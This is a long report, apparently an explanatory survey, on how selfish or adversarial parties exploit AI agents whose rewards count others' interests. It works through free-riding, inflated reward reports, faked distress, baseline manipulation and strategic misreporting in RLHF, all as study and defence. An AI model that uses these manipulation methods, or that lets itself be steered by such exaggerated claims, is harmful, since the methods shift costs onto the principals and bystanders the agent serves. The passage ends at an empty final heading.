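# Exploitation of considerate agents by selfish and adversarial agents

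## What considerate agents are and how they can be exploited

A considerate agent has an objective that gives positive weight to the interests of others. It may be a person, firm, robot or piece of software. Papers on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software agents learn from rewards by trial and error, usually call such agents "prosocial". Considerate agents avoid harming others and sometimes accept a lower payoff to help them. This disposition lets an agent that cares only about its own payoff exploit them by leaving the effort to them, overstating its own needs, standing in their way, or threatening things they care about.

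In a simulation from *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), a considerate agent gives up one point and saves another agent 90. Two agents on a grid must each make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and entry to a factory. Only one key on the map opens the factory, and agents lose a point for every step. An agent with no regard for the other makes its box and leaves with the key. It finishes on −24, while the other agent, which can never enter the factory, finishes on −123, including a 100-point penalty for failing its task. An agent that gives even a little weight to the other's score takes one more step to put the key back, and the two finish on −25 and −33.

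The second agent in this workshop cannot take advantage of the returned key because it follows a fixed routine the researchers wrote. An agent that could learn might notice that another agent looks after the key, then find out what else that agent will do for it. The difficulty is keeping the ninety points without teaching others to exploit the agent that provides them.

### From side effects to the interests of others

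Four ideas from reinforcement learning come up often in this subject. A reward function assigns a number to each action the agent takes in each situation, and so defines the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. A value function gives the total future reward an agent can expect from a given state of the world if it follows a certain policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from the reward for changes the agent makes to the world beyond its task.

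Designers want such a penalty because a reward function specifies the task and leaves out nearly everything else. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase. The usual remedy is to subtract β × d from the reward, where d measures how much the world differs from some baseline, such as its starting state, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is meant to make the agent do its task while changing little else.

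Choosing d is difficult. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out that a penalty on irreversible actions is the same for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire, so it gives no guidance to an agent that has to make an omelette. They proposed rewarding the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks. Breaking a vase would reduce this reward, because the agent could no longer do tasks that involve the vase. But the reward also gives the agent an incentive to take food away from a person who is eating, because the food, once eaten, will be unavailable for future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues removed that incentive by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and by ignoring tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

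Even with this correction, the measure counts only what the agent itself could still do. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) tested the consequences in *Be Considerate*, the conference version of the workshop paper, using a simulated kitchen. In one scenario, cooking leaves traces of peanut. An agent that considers only its own future tasks spends one step cleaning up, which is enough for itself but leaves the kitchen unusable for the next cook, who has an allergy. An agent that considers the next cook's tasks spends two steps and disinfects it. In another scenario, a tall agent puts the salt on the top shelf, which is convenient for itself but inconvenient for the shorter agent that follows.

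Results like these support changing the aim from "change the world little" to "do not harm others". Amodei and colleagues had already written in 2016 that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Alamdari and colleagues define a negative side effect as one that impedes the future wellbeing or agency of other agents. They multiply the others' expected future reward by a "caring coefficient" and add it to the agent's own. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision, such as a robot chef in a student kitchen that leaves some milk for those who come later. The paper's agent weighs the interests of others against its own task, but does not have to conform to their preferences or to local custom.

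The change of aim also makes exploitation possible. A penalty for breaking vases gives no one a way to manipulate the agent, since a vase has no strategy. Once the agent's reward depends on how other agents fare, those agents can influence its choices through what they do, what they claim to want and what they let happen to themselves. The 2022 paper explicitly rules this out by assuming that the other agents have fixed policies and act only after the considerate agent has finished.

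### The prisoner's dilemma and its extensions

Game theorists study agents that do respond to one another, and their standard model of the conflict between private and common interest is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. A robber who confesses while the other stays silent goes free. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent is the cooperative move and confessing is defection. With the payoffs commonly used for the game, where higher is better, the choices look like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

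| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 5 points for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for cooperating with one. Against a defector, the player gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is better for the individual in both cases, yet two defectors get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each.

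In the story, both prisoners care far more about their own freedom than about each other. A considerate player also weighs the other's payoff. If the other player cooperates, a player who cooperates instead of defecting loses 2 points and the other gains 3. If the other defects, the player loses 1 and the other gains 4. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) describes the usual way to formalise altruism in multi-agent learning as maximising a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs. With equal weights, a player cooperates whatever the other does. Two such players earn 3 each, but one paired with a selfish player earns nothing while the selfish player earns 5.

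When a game is repeated, players can defend themselves by responding to each other's past conduct. Over the first ten rounds of a game with no announced end, a selfish player who always defects earns 50 from a partner who always cooperates. The same player earns only 14 from a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, whereas steady cooperation with that partner earns 30. Conditional strategies like this, of which tit-for-tat is the best known, make cooperation the selfish player's better choice.

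Whether cooperators survive also depends on who meets whom. In evolutionary versions of the game, players with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves. If partners meet at random and a fraction p of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 3p on average and a defector 1 + 4p, so defectors always do better. In EvoLudo's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a set of interactive simulations, such a population ends up with only defectors. On a lattice, where each player interacts only with its nearest neighbours, cooperators may survive. The payoffs along a straight border between the two groups suggest why. If each player has four neighbours, a cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 9, while the defector facing it has one and earns 8. This protection is fragile, because a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns 12.

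Real conflicts seldom come down to a single choice between two labelled moves. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that cooperativeness is a property of policies, because only conduct over time can be cooperative, and often only by degrees. A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. To decide whether a longer game is a sequential social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones, play them against each other, and enter the long-run payoffs in a table like the one above. The game qualifies if mutual cooperation yields more than mutual defection, more than being exploited, and more than taking turns exploiting each other, and if at least one of two temptations is present. They call these greed, where exploiting a cooperator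 yields more than cooperating with it, and fear, where mutual defection yields more than being exploited.

In their Gathering game, two players collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes a rival from the game for a while after two hits. Firing the beam earns no reward, so its only use is to keep the apples for oneself. Agents that learned by trial and error became aggressive when apples were scarce or when hits kept the rival away for long, and less so when apples were plentiful. Gathering and a second game, in which wolves hunt together, both produced the payoff table of a prisoner's dilemma, yet the same change in conditions could encourage cooperation in one and discourage it in the other. The payoff table therefore captures the incentives but leaves out much of what determines how agents behave.

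Greed and fear also call for different responses. An agent that defects from fear would cooperate if it trusted its partner, and a considerate partner can reassure it. An agent that defects from greed defects because it expects its partner to cooperate, so reassurance encourages it to defect. The prisoner's dilemma gives players both motives, and an observer cannot tell from a single defection which one caused it.

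### Exploitation and generosity

Exploitation means gaining from another agent's concern for others in a way that leaves that agent, or those it serves, worse off than a less considerate policy would have. "Worse off" has to take into account everything the considerate agent is trying to achieve. If it referred only to the agent's own score, every gift would count as exploitation, including the step spent on returning the key. Suppose the agent gives the other agent's score half the weight of its own. It then values keeping the key at −85.5 and returning it at −41.5, so returning the key serves its goals better even though it lowers its own score by one point.

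Greater kindness can pass the same test. In the workshop, an agent that values the other's score more than its own lets the other use the key first. It loses 8 points and the other gains 8, so their total stays at −58. The agent prefers this result and nobody manoeuvred it into waiting, even if an observer might think its kindness excessive.

When the equal-weight cooperator plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a selfish partner who always defects, it gets 0 each round and the partner gets 5, a sum of 5. If the cooperator had made its help conditional and the partner had responded by cooperating, each would have received 3 per round, a sum of 6. The cooperator therefore does worse even by its own standard, the sum of both payoffs, because the partner learns that defection has no penalty. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) claims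 more generally that rational agents will exploit an unconditionally cooperative one. It calls an agent robust against exploitation if the agent stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other side is uncooperative. In the paper's experiments, the language model GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning effort, was not robust in this sense against agents trained only for their own reward.

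The test gives a less comfortable answer when the partner would defect no matter what. Withholding help then lowers the sum of the payoffs from 5 to 2, so an agent that weights both payoffs equally should keep giving. There can still be reasons to stop. The gifts may help defectors multiply, or the agent may be acting for a principal, meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf it works. A negotiating agent that keeps giving then leaves its principal with 0 instead of 1, giving away what belongs to the principal.

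### Four routes

Free-riding is the simplest form of exploitation and requires no deceit. The exploiter stops contributing and lets the considerate agent make up the difference. In the workshop, the considerate agent begins to haul extra materials to the factory for its successor as its caring coefficient rises. Alamdari and colleagues found that this lowers the two agents' average score, since the successor could have fetched the materials at least as easily. A successor that could learn would therefore have an incentive to free-ride by bringing no materials itself.

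Misreporting changes what the considerate agent believes about a party's interests. The agent multiplies each party's interest by a coefficient, so believing a party that reports ten times its real loss has the same effect as caring about that party ten times as much. In another of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, an agent detours around a garden whose owner loses 20 points when anyone walks through it. The agent spends 50 points on a fence only when its concern for the owner is ten times as strong. An owner who could claim a loss of 200 might get the fence without the extra concern. The student who invents a peanut allergy also gets a disinfected kitchen by misreporting.

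An exploiter can obstruct a considerate agent, without making any false claim, by putting itself where the agent can proceed only by hurting the exploiter. For example, someone who sits in a factory doorway can hold up an agent that won't push past them, and it is worth their while to stay as long as they gain more from the delay than they lose by sitting there. The more reliably the agent avoids causing harm, the safer obstruction is for the exploiter.

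When an exploiter makes a threat, it says it will cause the harm itself. For example, it might say it will throw away the key and leave the next ten workers locked out unless the considerate agent makes a box for it. A selfish agent that had already finished its own box would ignore this threat. A considerate agent can be threatened with harm to anyone it cares about, so the more agents it cares about, the more ways there are to threaten it.

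### Selfish and adversarial exploiters

An agent that merely wants more for itself can use any of these routes, and so can one that means harm. A selfish agent is indifferent to what others get and exploits them only while it benefits from doing so, so a considerate agent can protect itself by changing the incentives. In the ten-round example, the selfish player's return from constant defection falls from 50 to 14 once its partner retaliates, which is less than the 30 it would get from cooperating.

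An adversarial agent deliberately manipulates another agent's dispositions or wants it to fail, even if it does worse itself as a result. Alamdari and colleagues note that the coefficient that makes an agent care about others could also be set to make it reduce their wellbeing. Consider a player that subtracts its partner's payoff from its own. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 3 = 0 to it, mutual defection is worth 1 − 1 = 0, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 0 = 5. Retaliation would reduce a selfish player's payoff from 3 to 1 each round, but this player gets 0 either way, so a promise of renewed cooperation gives it no reason to stop defecting. Other adversaries are not spiteful but plan further ahead, accepting losses now to train a partner to give way later. A considerate agent that sees only the first few rounds may be unable to tell either kind from a selfish partner that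 would have accepted mutual cooperation.

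## Putting others' interests into the reward, and what a strategic recipient can gain

How much an exploiter can gain from a considerate agent depends on how the agent's reward accounts for others' interests. The formulas in *Be Considerate* are short, and its simulated worlds are small enough that readers can check the results by hand.

### Ways to count others

In the basic version, the considerate agent does its own task first and the other agents act once it has finished. Until its last step, the agent receives α₁ · r₁, which is its own reward r₁ times a caring coefficient for itself. On the last step it receives

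α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

Here s′ is the state in which the agent leaves the world, and F(s′) estimates how well the others will fare from there. γ discounts later rewards, and α₂ is the caring coefficient for others. An agent with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 is selfish, and one with α₁ = 0 ignores its own reward.

The agent does not know exactly what the others want. It works from a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V), which may describe several agents or several guesses about one agent. Alamdari and colleagues define the term for others in different ways:

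| Version | Term for others | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ P(V) · V(s′) | Good average prospects |
| Worst case | lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0 | A better outcome under the bleakest possibility |
| No negative change | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Leaving nobody worse off than in the starting state s₀ |
| Worst-off agent | lowest αᵢ · (expected value for agent i) | Better prospects for whoever fares worst |

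The last version gives each agent i its own coefficient αᵢ but does not specify which agents should get a coefficient above zero. The designer can also sum the weighted values instead of taking the lowest.

A small example shows how the first three differ. Six agents enter a grid through different doors, and each wants to play with the same doll. The first agent has a coefficient of 10 for the others and decides where to leave the doll. Under the expected-value version, it puts the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case version, it shortens the longest walk to the doll. Under the no-negative-change version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the six.

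If the agent is rewarded or penalized for the others' prospects only at the end of its task, it can avoid a penalty for poor prospects by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues proved that an agent using the expected-value version will finish if every step has a negative reward, the agent does not discount later rewards, and some policy is certain to end the task.

### The thresholds in Craft World

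The workshop with the single key is in a simulation called Craft World. When both agents work there at the same time, the considerate agent receives its own reward at every step plus α₂ times the reward it believes the other has just received. The other agent follows a fixed routine. It picks up the key if it is available, collects a hammer and wood, makes its box, and puts the key back near the exit. If the key is missing, the agent waits there.

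The considerate agent learned one of three policies, depending on α₂. The last column gives the value of each policy to an agent with α₁ = 1:

| Policy | Considerate agent | Other agent | Total | Value to the considerate agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 | −24 − 123α₂ |
| Use the key first, then return it | −25 | −33 | −58 | −25 − 33α₂ |
| Let the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 | −33 − 25α₂ |

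Both thresholds follow from the last column. The considerate agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so it returns the key if 90α₂ exceeds 1, which means α₂ must be above 1/90, or about 0.011. It loses 8 points by letting the other agent go first and saves that agent 8, so it waits only if 8α₂ exceeds 8, which means α₂ must be above 1.

The first threshold is so low because the other agent gains far more from the key than the considerate agent loses by taking the extra step. The exact value of α₂ matters a great deal when the recipient is strategic, but a designer might miss this because any value between 0.02 and 0.98 produces the same behaviour in this example.

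### When the recipient can lie

Two assumptions protect the method from exploitation. The other agents have fixed policies and never learn what the considerate agent will do for them. They also have no opportunity to misreport their rewards or value functions, because the considerate agent is given estimates of these. Alamdari and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that an agent often cannot compel people to cooperate, so it should treat them as part of its environment. In the 2021 version, they suggest that designers could obtain the estimates by observing the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing. In the 2022 version, they warn that inaccurate estimates could lead the agent to do harm.

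Now suppose that the considerate agent has α₂ = 0.5 and learns the other agent's rewards by asking, and that the other agent multiplies every reward it reports by m. The considerate agent then values returning the key at −25 − 16.5m and waiting at −33 − 12.5m, so it prefers to wait whenever m is above 2. If it waits, the other agent finishes on −25 instead of −33, and the considerate agent finishes on −33 instead of −25. The lie transfers 8 points to the liar and leaves their total at −58. This derivation is original to this report, and Alamdari and colleagues did not test such a case.

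The considerate agent also loses by its own standard, so the recipient has exploited it. With the true rewards and a coefficient of 0.5, the considerate agent values returning the key at −41.5 and waiting at −45.5.

In general, the recipient has to overstate its rewards by a factor of more than 1/α₂. It must claim more than ten times its true rewards if α₂ is 0.1, but only about 11% more if α₂ is 0.9. Greater concern for the recipient therefore makes the agent easier to deceive, and the smaller lie is also harder to detect.

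Exaggeration can even help the pair as a whole. An agent with a coefficient of 0.005 leaves with the key, although returning it would save the other agent 90 points. If the other agent triples its reported rewards, the effective coefficient rises to 0.015, the first agent returns the key, and their combined score improves by 89 points. The considerate agent sees only a large reported need and can't tell whether it is correcting its own indifference or giving in to a greedy recipient.

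In the garden example, a lie lowers the total reward. Alamdari and colleagues call the gardener Alice and the third agent Bob. The considerate agent can go around Alice's flowers, but Bob will walk through them unless the agent builds the 50-point fence. Suppose the agent gives everyone a coefficient of 1 and the fence adds d steps to Bob's route. The agent should not build the fence, because it would save Alice 20 points but take 50 + d from the agent and Bob combined. If Alice claims she would lose more than 50 + d points without it, the agent builds it. Alice gains 20 points, but the three together lose 30 + d. Bob loses d points even though he neither lied nor believed the lie.

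### The weak point of each version

The lies so far worked by changing the scale of the reported rewards. Simply claiming to be miserable does not work against the expected-value version. If Alice reports that her life is 1,000 points worse whatever the agent does, every option loses the same 1,000 points, so the agent's choice stays the same.

This claim does work against the worst-off-agent version. Take two recipients, A and B, with equal coefficients, and suppose that the considerate agent can leave the doll in either of two places at no cost to itself. These payoffs are invented for illustration:

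| | Place X | Place Y |
|---|---|---|
| A's true value | −2 | −8 |
| B's true value | −6 | −1 |
| B's claimed value | −16 | −11 |

With honest reports, the lowest value is −6 at X and −8 at Y, so the agent chooses X. If B claims to be 10 points worse off everywhere, B appears to be the worst-off recipient in both places, A's values no longer affect the result, and the agent chooses Y. B improves from −6 to −1, and A falls from −2 to −8. A is then the recipient who is really worst off, even though this version is designed to protect that recipient. An agent that added up the values would choose X despite the claim.

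In this version, the effect of a coefficient depends on the sign of the values. When all the values are negative, as in these examples, a higher αᵢ makes agent i appear worse off and so gives it more influence, but when they are positive, it makes agent i appear better off and reduces its influence. The 2024 paper also suggests giving larger coefficients to agents with lower expected returns. That softens the all-or-nothing effect of taking the minimum, but a recipient who claims to have low expected returns still gains weight for everything else it reports.

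The worst-case version requires even less persuasion, because it uses the lowest value among all possibilities with a probability above zero, however small. Alamdari and colleagues intended it for avoiding rare disasters, but it also means that someone seeking special treatment only needs a story the agent cannot rule out. A robot chef that gives a one-in-a-million chance to a severe allergy has to disinfect the kitchen as if the allergy were certain, provided that the value function for that allergy gives the lowest value of all those it considers.

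Under the no-negative-change version, the considerate agent has no incentive to give gifts, because once a recipient is as well off as it was at the start, further improvements add nothing to the agent's reward. This version follows the baseline comparison of Krakovna and colleagues, who took the baseline as given and left the choice of it to later work. A recipient that can influence the baseline can recover the gifts by exaggerating how well off it was at the start. The lower of the current and starting values is then always the current one, so the formula becomes identical to the expected-value version, and the agent gives gifts to compensate for losses that never happened.

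A recipient can also change the baseline without lying. In the doll example, someone could move the doll beside their own door before the considerate agent arrives, making that position the starting state. Moving it back towards the others would then count as harm to that person, and the benefit to everyone else would not count.

Another version in the papers limits how much each claim can count by replacing other agents' rewards with the number of agents who will be able to carry out a certain task. In its test, an agent must leave a mail-room key in one of three places, which two, four and all five of the future users can reach, respectively. The agent chooses the first and nearest place with a coefficient of 1, the second with 5, and the distant third with 25. Claims of urgency have no effect here, because each user counts as one in five. False claims about access still work, because at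 a coefficient of 5, each user who falsely denies having access to the second place lowers its value by one point, while the value of the third stays the same.

### Comparing reward scales

Even if everyone is honest, the agent needs a way to compare one party's points with another's, which Alamdari and colleagues list among the method's limitations. Agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and although designers could adjust the caring coefficients to compensate, suitable values may be hard to find. Each coefficient then both expresses concern and converts units. A coefficient of 0.5 has a clear meaning in Craft World because both agents lose one point per step, but in the garden someone had to decide that trampled flowers are as bad as twenty steps.

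Watching people's behaviour does not reveal a common scale for their rewards. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that doubling all of one agent's rewards leaves that agent's best policy unchanged, so an observer who sees only behaviour cannot detect the doubling. Yet the doubling may change which policy maximises the sum of everyone's rewards. One remedy is to rescale each agent's returns so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. The paper also adapts voting rules, which use only each agent's ranking of policies.

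Rescaling stops the recipient from gaining by multiplying everything by m. Across the three Craft World outcomes, the recipient scores 0 if it is locked out, about 0.92 if it goes second and 1 if it goes first, whatever m is. But it can still lie about how the outcomes compare. The best and worst outcomes are 98 points apart, so a coefficient of 0.5 per point becomes 49 for the whole range. The considerate agent loses 8 points by waiting, so it waits if the recipient claims a gap of more than 8/49, or about 0.16, between going first and going second. The true gap is about 0.08, but a recipient that reports 0.8 for going second claims a gap of 0.2 and gets the key first.

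Rescaling also treats a trivial interest as equal to a vital one. Someone whose outcomes range from −25 to −27 gets the same 0-to-1 range as someone who faces a 100-point penalty. Designers still use such methods. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) rescales each stakeholder's set of weights to a common length before averaging them. It mentions rules that resist strategic reporting, but only as an alternative. Under its main rule, a stakeholder who cares equally about two criteria could put all their weight on the one they expect others to neglect.

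### The cost of making honesty pay

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this property in a common way of training language models, in which people compare outputs and the system learns a reward from their choices. They proved that people can manipulate both a method that maximises the sum of people's welfare and one that maximises the welfare of the worst-off. In their worst case for the first method, one person who disagrees with everyone else exaggerates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody, and average welfare falls almost to zero even though a much better policy is available.

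With k people, any method that fully protects against manipulation (a strategyproof method) can do k times worse than the best policy in the worst case. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter fails when everyone else disagrees with that voter, and choosing between two options fails when both are bad.

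As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating how much each person values each feature, taking the median of those estimates and planning cautiously around the uncertainty. A person who is above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. Under certain conditions on the data and the available policies, the method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and samples grow. The method would not help the considerate agent in Craft World, because there is only one recipient and the median would simply be that recipient's report.

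People can also mislead an agent that observes their conduct instead of asking for reports. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Critch and colleagues consider a robot that watches several people act and then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. A strategic person can behave as if they like or dislike something more than they do. The researchers give an algorithm that quickly calculates the most effective misleading demonstration for a widely used family of learning methods.

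Their remedy is to observe people whose actions have real consequences for themselves. They assign a weight to what a person gains from the demonstration itself, relative to what that person gains from the robot's later behaviour. If this weight is high enough, honest behaviour is best under every rule. Lower weights may also reduce manipulation. In an example with three voters and three options, a voter had reason to act strategically under a third of all possible preferences when demonstrations had no consequences, and under a ninth when the demonstration counted as much as the outcome. In their simulated grid, however, the strategic person became honest only when the weight was above about 100.

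So for a considerate agent, an action that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of need than a claim. A recipient in the workshop loses nothing by saying that eight steps of waiting are unbearable. If it has to give up 20 points of its own to avoid the wait, it would lose more by pretending than the 8 points it could gain. The test is less reliable for comparing different people, since someone with plenty to spare can give up more and so appear to have a greater need.

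### Estimating others' interests without asking

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) avoids reports by having the agent evaluate the other's situation as if it were its own. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each action in each state. It makes this estimate for itself, then constructs a state in which the two agents have swapped positions and uses its own estimates to judge how good that state would be. It averages the two values using a selfishness weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means it considers only itself and 0 means it considers only the other.

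In one test, a robot earned a point for every step it stayed in operation while a cat wandered around the same room. The robot and the cat could each injure the other in a collision. More selfish robots injured the cat more often, which also removed the only danger to themselves. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. In a second test, a robot and a human collected nine batteries, the first worth 1 point to its collector and each further one 0.1 less. They split the batteries most equally when the robot's selfishness weight was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the human, even though the human moved at random.

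Exaggerated claims have no effect on this agent, because it never asks the recipient how much anything is worth to them. A strategic recipient would have to change what the agent sees. In the battery test, the robot could see how many batteries the human had collected. A human with five batteries gains 0.5 from the next one, but if they could hide those five, the robot would value the next one at 1. The researchers also helped the robot a great deal by programming the swap of positions by hand and letting it imagine the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight.

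The drawback of this protection is that the agent overlooks real differences between itself and others. A robot that cannot suffer from peanuts has no reason to disinfect a kitchen for someone with an allergy. Bussmann and colleagues recognise that people disagree about food and that a cat would not enjoy being plugged into a wall socket, and they suggest that the other agent might signal when it has suffered a large loss, so that the robot can learn where its empathy fails. Someone with an allergy could use this signal to correct the robot, but someone without one could fake it.

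## Whose interests to count: people, AI systems and adversaries

A designer who gives an agent caring coefficients also has to decide who gets one. Alamdari and colleagues note that a coefficient of zero makes the considerate agent oblivious to its effects on that party. Forgetting someone has the same result. If the designer in the garden example had never heard of Alice, the agent would walk through her flowers just as if the designer had decided the flowers didn't matter.

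Standing is the status of having one's interests counted in a decision. The term comes from law, where a person with standing has the right to take part in a case. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses it more narrowly, for having one's ethical views included when an AI system derives its values from a group. A being's interests can count even if its ethical views are not included. A calf has interests but no ethical views, and a country that takes away a prisoner's vote can still owe him food.

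Baum's central argument, which applies to both senses, is that designers cannot tell an AI system to work out for itself who should have standing, because the system needs an initial group whose opinions it consults. Democracies face the same problem when they vote on who may vote. Women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. A related difficulty arises with language models that are meant to answer as a certain population would, because someone has to pick the population first. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) ask which population a general model like ChatGPT should match.

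A designer can also decide whose interests to count without realizing it. Baum describes a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from the people inside it, who gain from speed while nearly everyone else bears the pollution. Learning only from them gives everyone outside the car a coefficient of zero, though the method looks neutral. In a study Baum cites, the way a car was programmed changed its energy use per mile by 13%.

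### Everyone affected, or principals first

The case for counting everyone affected is that an injury is just as bad for someone who did not hire the agent, such as the cook with the peanut allergy, who is a stranger to the robot chef. Baum extends the argument to future generations and to animals. Children under 15 make up about a quarter of the world's people, but their parents can speak for them, whereas people generally care less about those who will live long after them. Baum also argues that robots managing livestock could continue the abuse of farm animals if they learned their values only from humans, and might make it worse by replacing a farmhand who feels some empathy.

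The more parties an agent gives positive weight to, the more can try to gain by exaggerating their interests. The agent's principal may bear the loss, which can be large in a negotiation. A buyer's agent that gives the seller's money the same weight as the buyer's has no reason to haggle, because a lower price moves money from one to the other and leaves the sum unchanged. As long as the sale is worthwhile, a selfish seller can name almost any price.

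The seller has their own representative, and a principal can correct or dismiss an agent that serves them badly. These are good reasons to put principals first and to count other people's interests only as limits on the harm an agent may do. OpenAI adds an argument about developers' power, saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level.

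In Alamdari and colleagues' formulas, this position means using the no-negative-change version for everyone except the principals. A robot chef built this way would disinfect a kitchen it had contaminated but would not buy milk for the next cook.

The position works less well for those who have no representative, such as animals and future people. It can also miss harms that are small in each case but large in total. One car driving slightly too fast does no measurable damage to anyone, so a limit on harm might never apply to it. But Baum points out that a 13% difference in energy use is enormous across a global fleet.

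### AI systems as parties or as stand-ins

Considerate agents increasingly deal with other software agents. When a purchasing bot reports that a delay will lose it 20 points, the loss is normally its owner's, so a considerate agent that counts both the bot and the owner counts the loss twice. This is the main reason to count people and treat AI systems as stand-ins for them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Baum quotes, goes further and argues that nobody should build machines that would merit standing, and that machines should be inferior by design and have no rights. Baum replies that this could mean giving up some of the most capable systems.

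If an AI system can suffer, however, an agent that considers only owners' interests will overlook that suffering, because it is not the owner's loss. This is the best argument for counting AI systems in their own right. Baum draws on the legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard, who proposed three criteria for giving an AI system legal standing: complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits. Baum thinks the bar for moral standing should, if anything, be lower, since a being can matter without being able to function in court. Hubbard also argued that denying standing to entities that deserve it as much as people do would undermine the egalitarian basis of democratic society.

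It is hard to tell which systems have welfare. Owners can train or instruct a bot to plead distress and lose nothing by it. Even developers do not claim to know. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and conduct it intends for its Claude models, that it is uncertain whether Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. A designer could give each system's interests a small coefficient that reflects the probability that it has welfare, but these coefficients add up when there are many copies.

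### Removing a malicious preference

Some parties want others to suffer. The economist John Harsanyi held that morality consists in satisfying people's preferences, but in his 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* he excluded antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that our duty to help people get what they want comes from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another. He still counted people with malicious preferences as members of the moral community, and excluded only the hostile part of their personality.

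The computer scientist Stuart Russell applied this idea to machines in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He describes a person's utility as their own wellbeing plus a coefficient times someone else's wellbeing. The coefficient is positive for a person who cares about the other, zero for one who is indifferent, and negative for one who enjoys the other's suffering. In these terms, Harsanyi's rule sets negative coefficients to zero.

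To see how this differs from excluding the person, suppose Victor and Dana both use a workshop, and a considerate agent decides who gets a key. Victor has a coefficient of −2 for Dana, so he gains 2 points for every point she loses.

| | Both get a key | Only Victor gets one | Only Dana gets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor's own wellbeing | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Dana's own wellbeing | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Total including Victor's malice | 0 | 4 | −6 |
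| Total without the malice | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Total without Victor | 5 | 0 | 6 |

If the agent counts everything, including Victor's malice, it locks Dana out, although this makes Victor's own life slightly worse. If it ignores only the malice, it gives both of them a key. If it ignores Victor altogether, it locks him out, taking 5 points from him to give Dana 1.

Even weak malice can have this effect if enough people share it. Thirty onlookers who each gained a twentieth of a point for every point Dana lost would also get her locked out, even if Victor bore her no ill will. Excluding their preference for her losses prevents this too, while still counting all their other interests.

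Removing only malicious preferences also protects people who are falsely accused. Suppose Victor is harmless and Dana falsely accuses him of malice. An agent that excludes malicious people will lock him out, so Dana gains a point by lying. If the agent instead excludes only malicious preferences, it finds nothing to remove, and both still get a key.

But Victor can get around the filter by presenting his malice as a need. If he claims that noise from Dana's work gives him migraines, the agent will count this as part of his wellbeing, and a claimed loss of more than 6 points is enough to get her locked out. Conversely, if Dana has been breaking Victor's tools, he has a good reason to want her kept out, but she could persuade the agent that he is merely spiteful. The agent therefore has to judge motives, which are harder to observe than preferences.

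Russell points out that envy and pride have the same mathematical form as sadism, because people who judge their success by comparison with others are better off when the others lose. A worker who resents earning half as much as a colleague for the same work may also prefer that the colleague earn less. If a designer gives zero weight to every preference for others to be worse off, the agent will ignore spite, but it may also ignore a justified complaint about unfair treatment.

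Harsanyi's rule removes malicious preferences, so it does nothing about selfish exploiters. The recipient who lied to be the first to get the workshop key wanted to save eight steps and didn't care about the considerate agent's loss, so it had no malicious preference to remove.

### Withdrawing standing from adversaries

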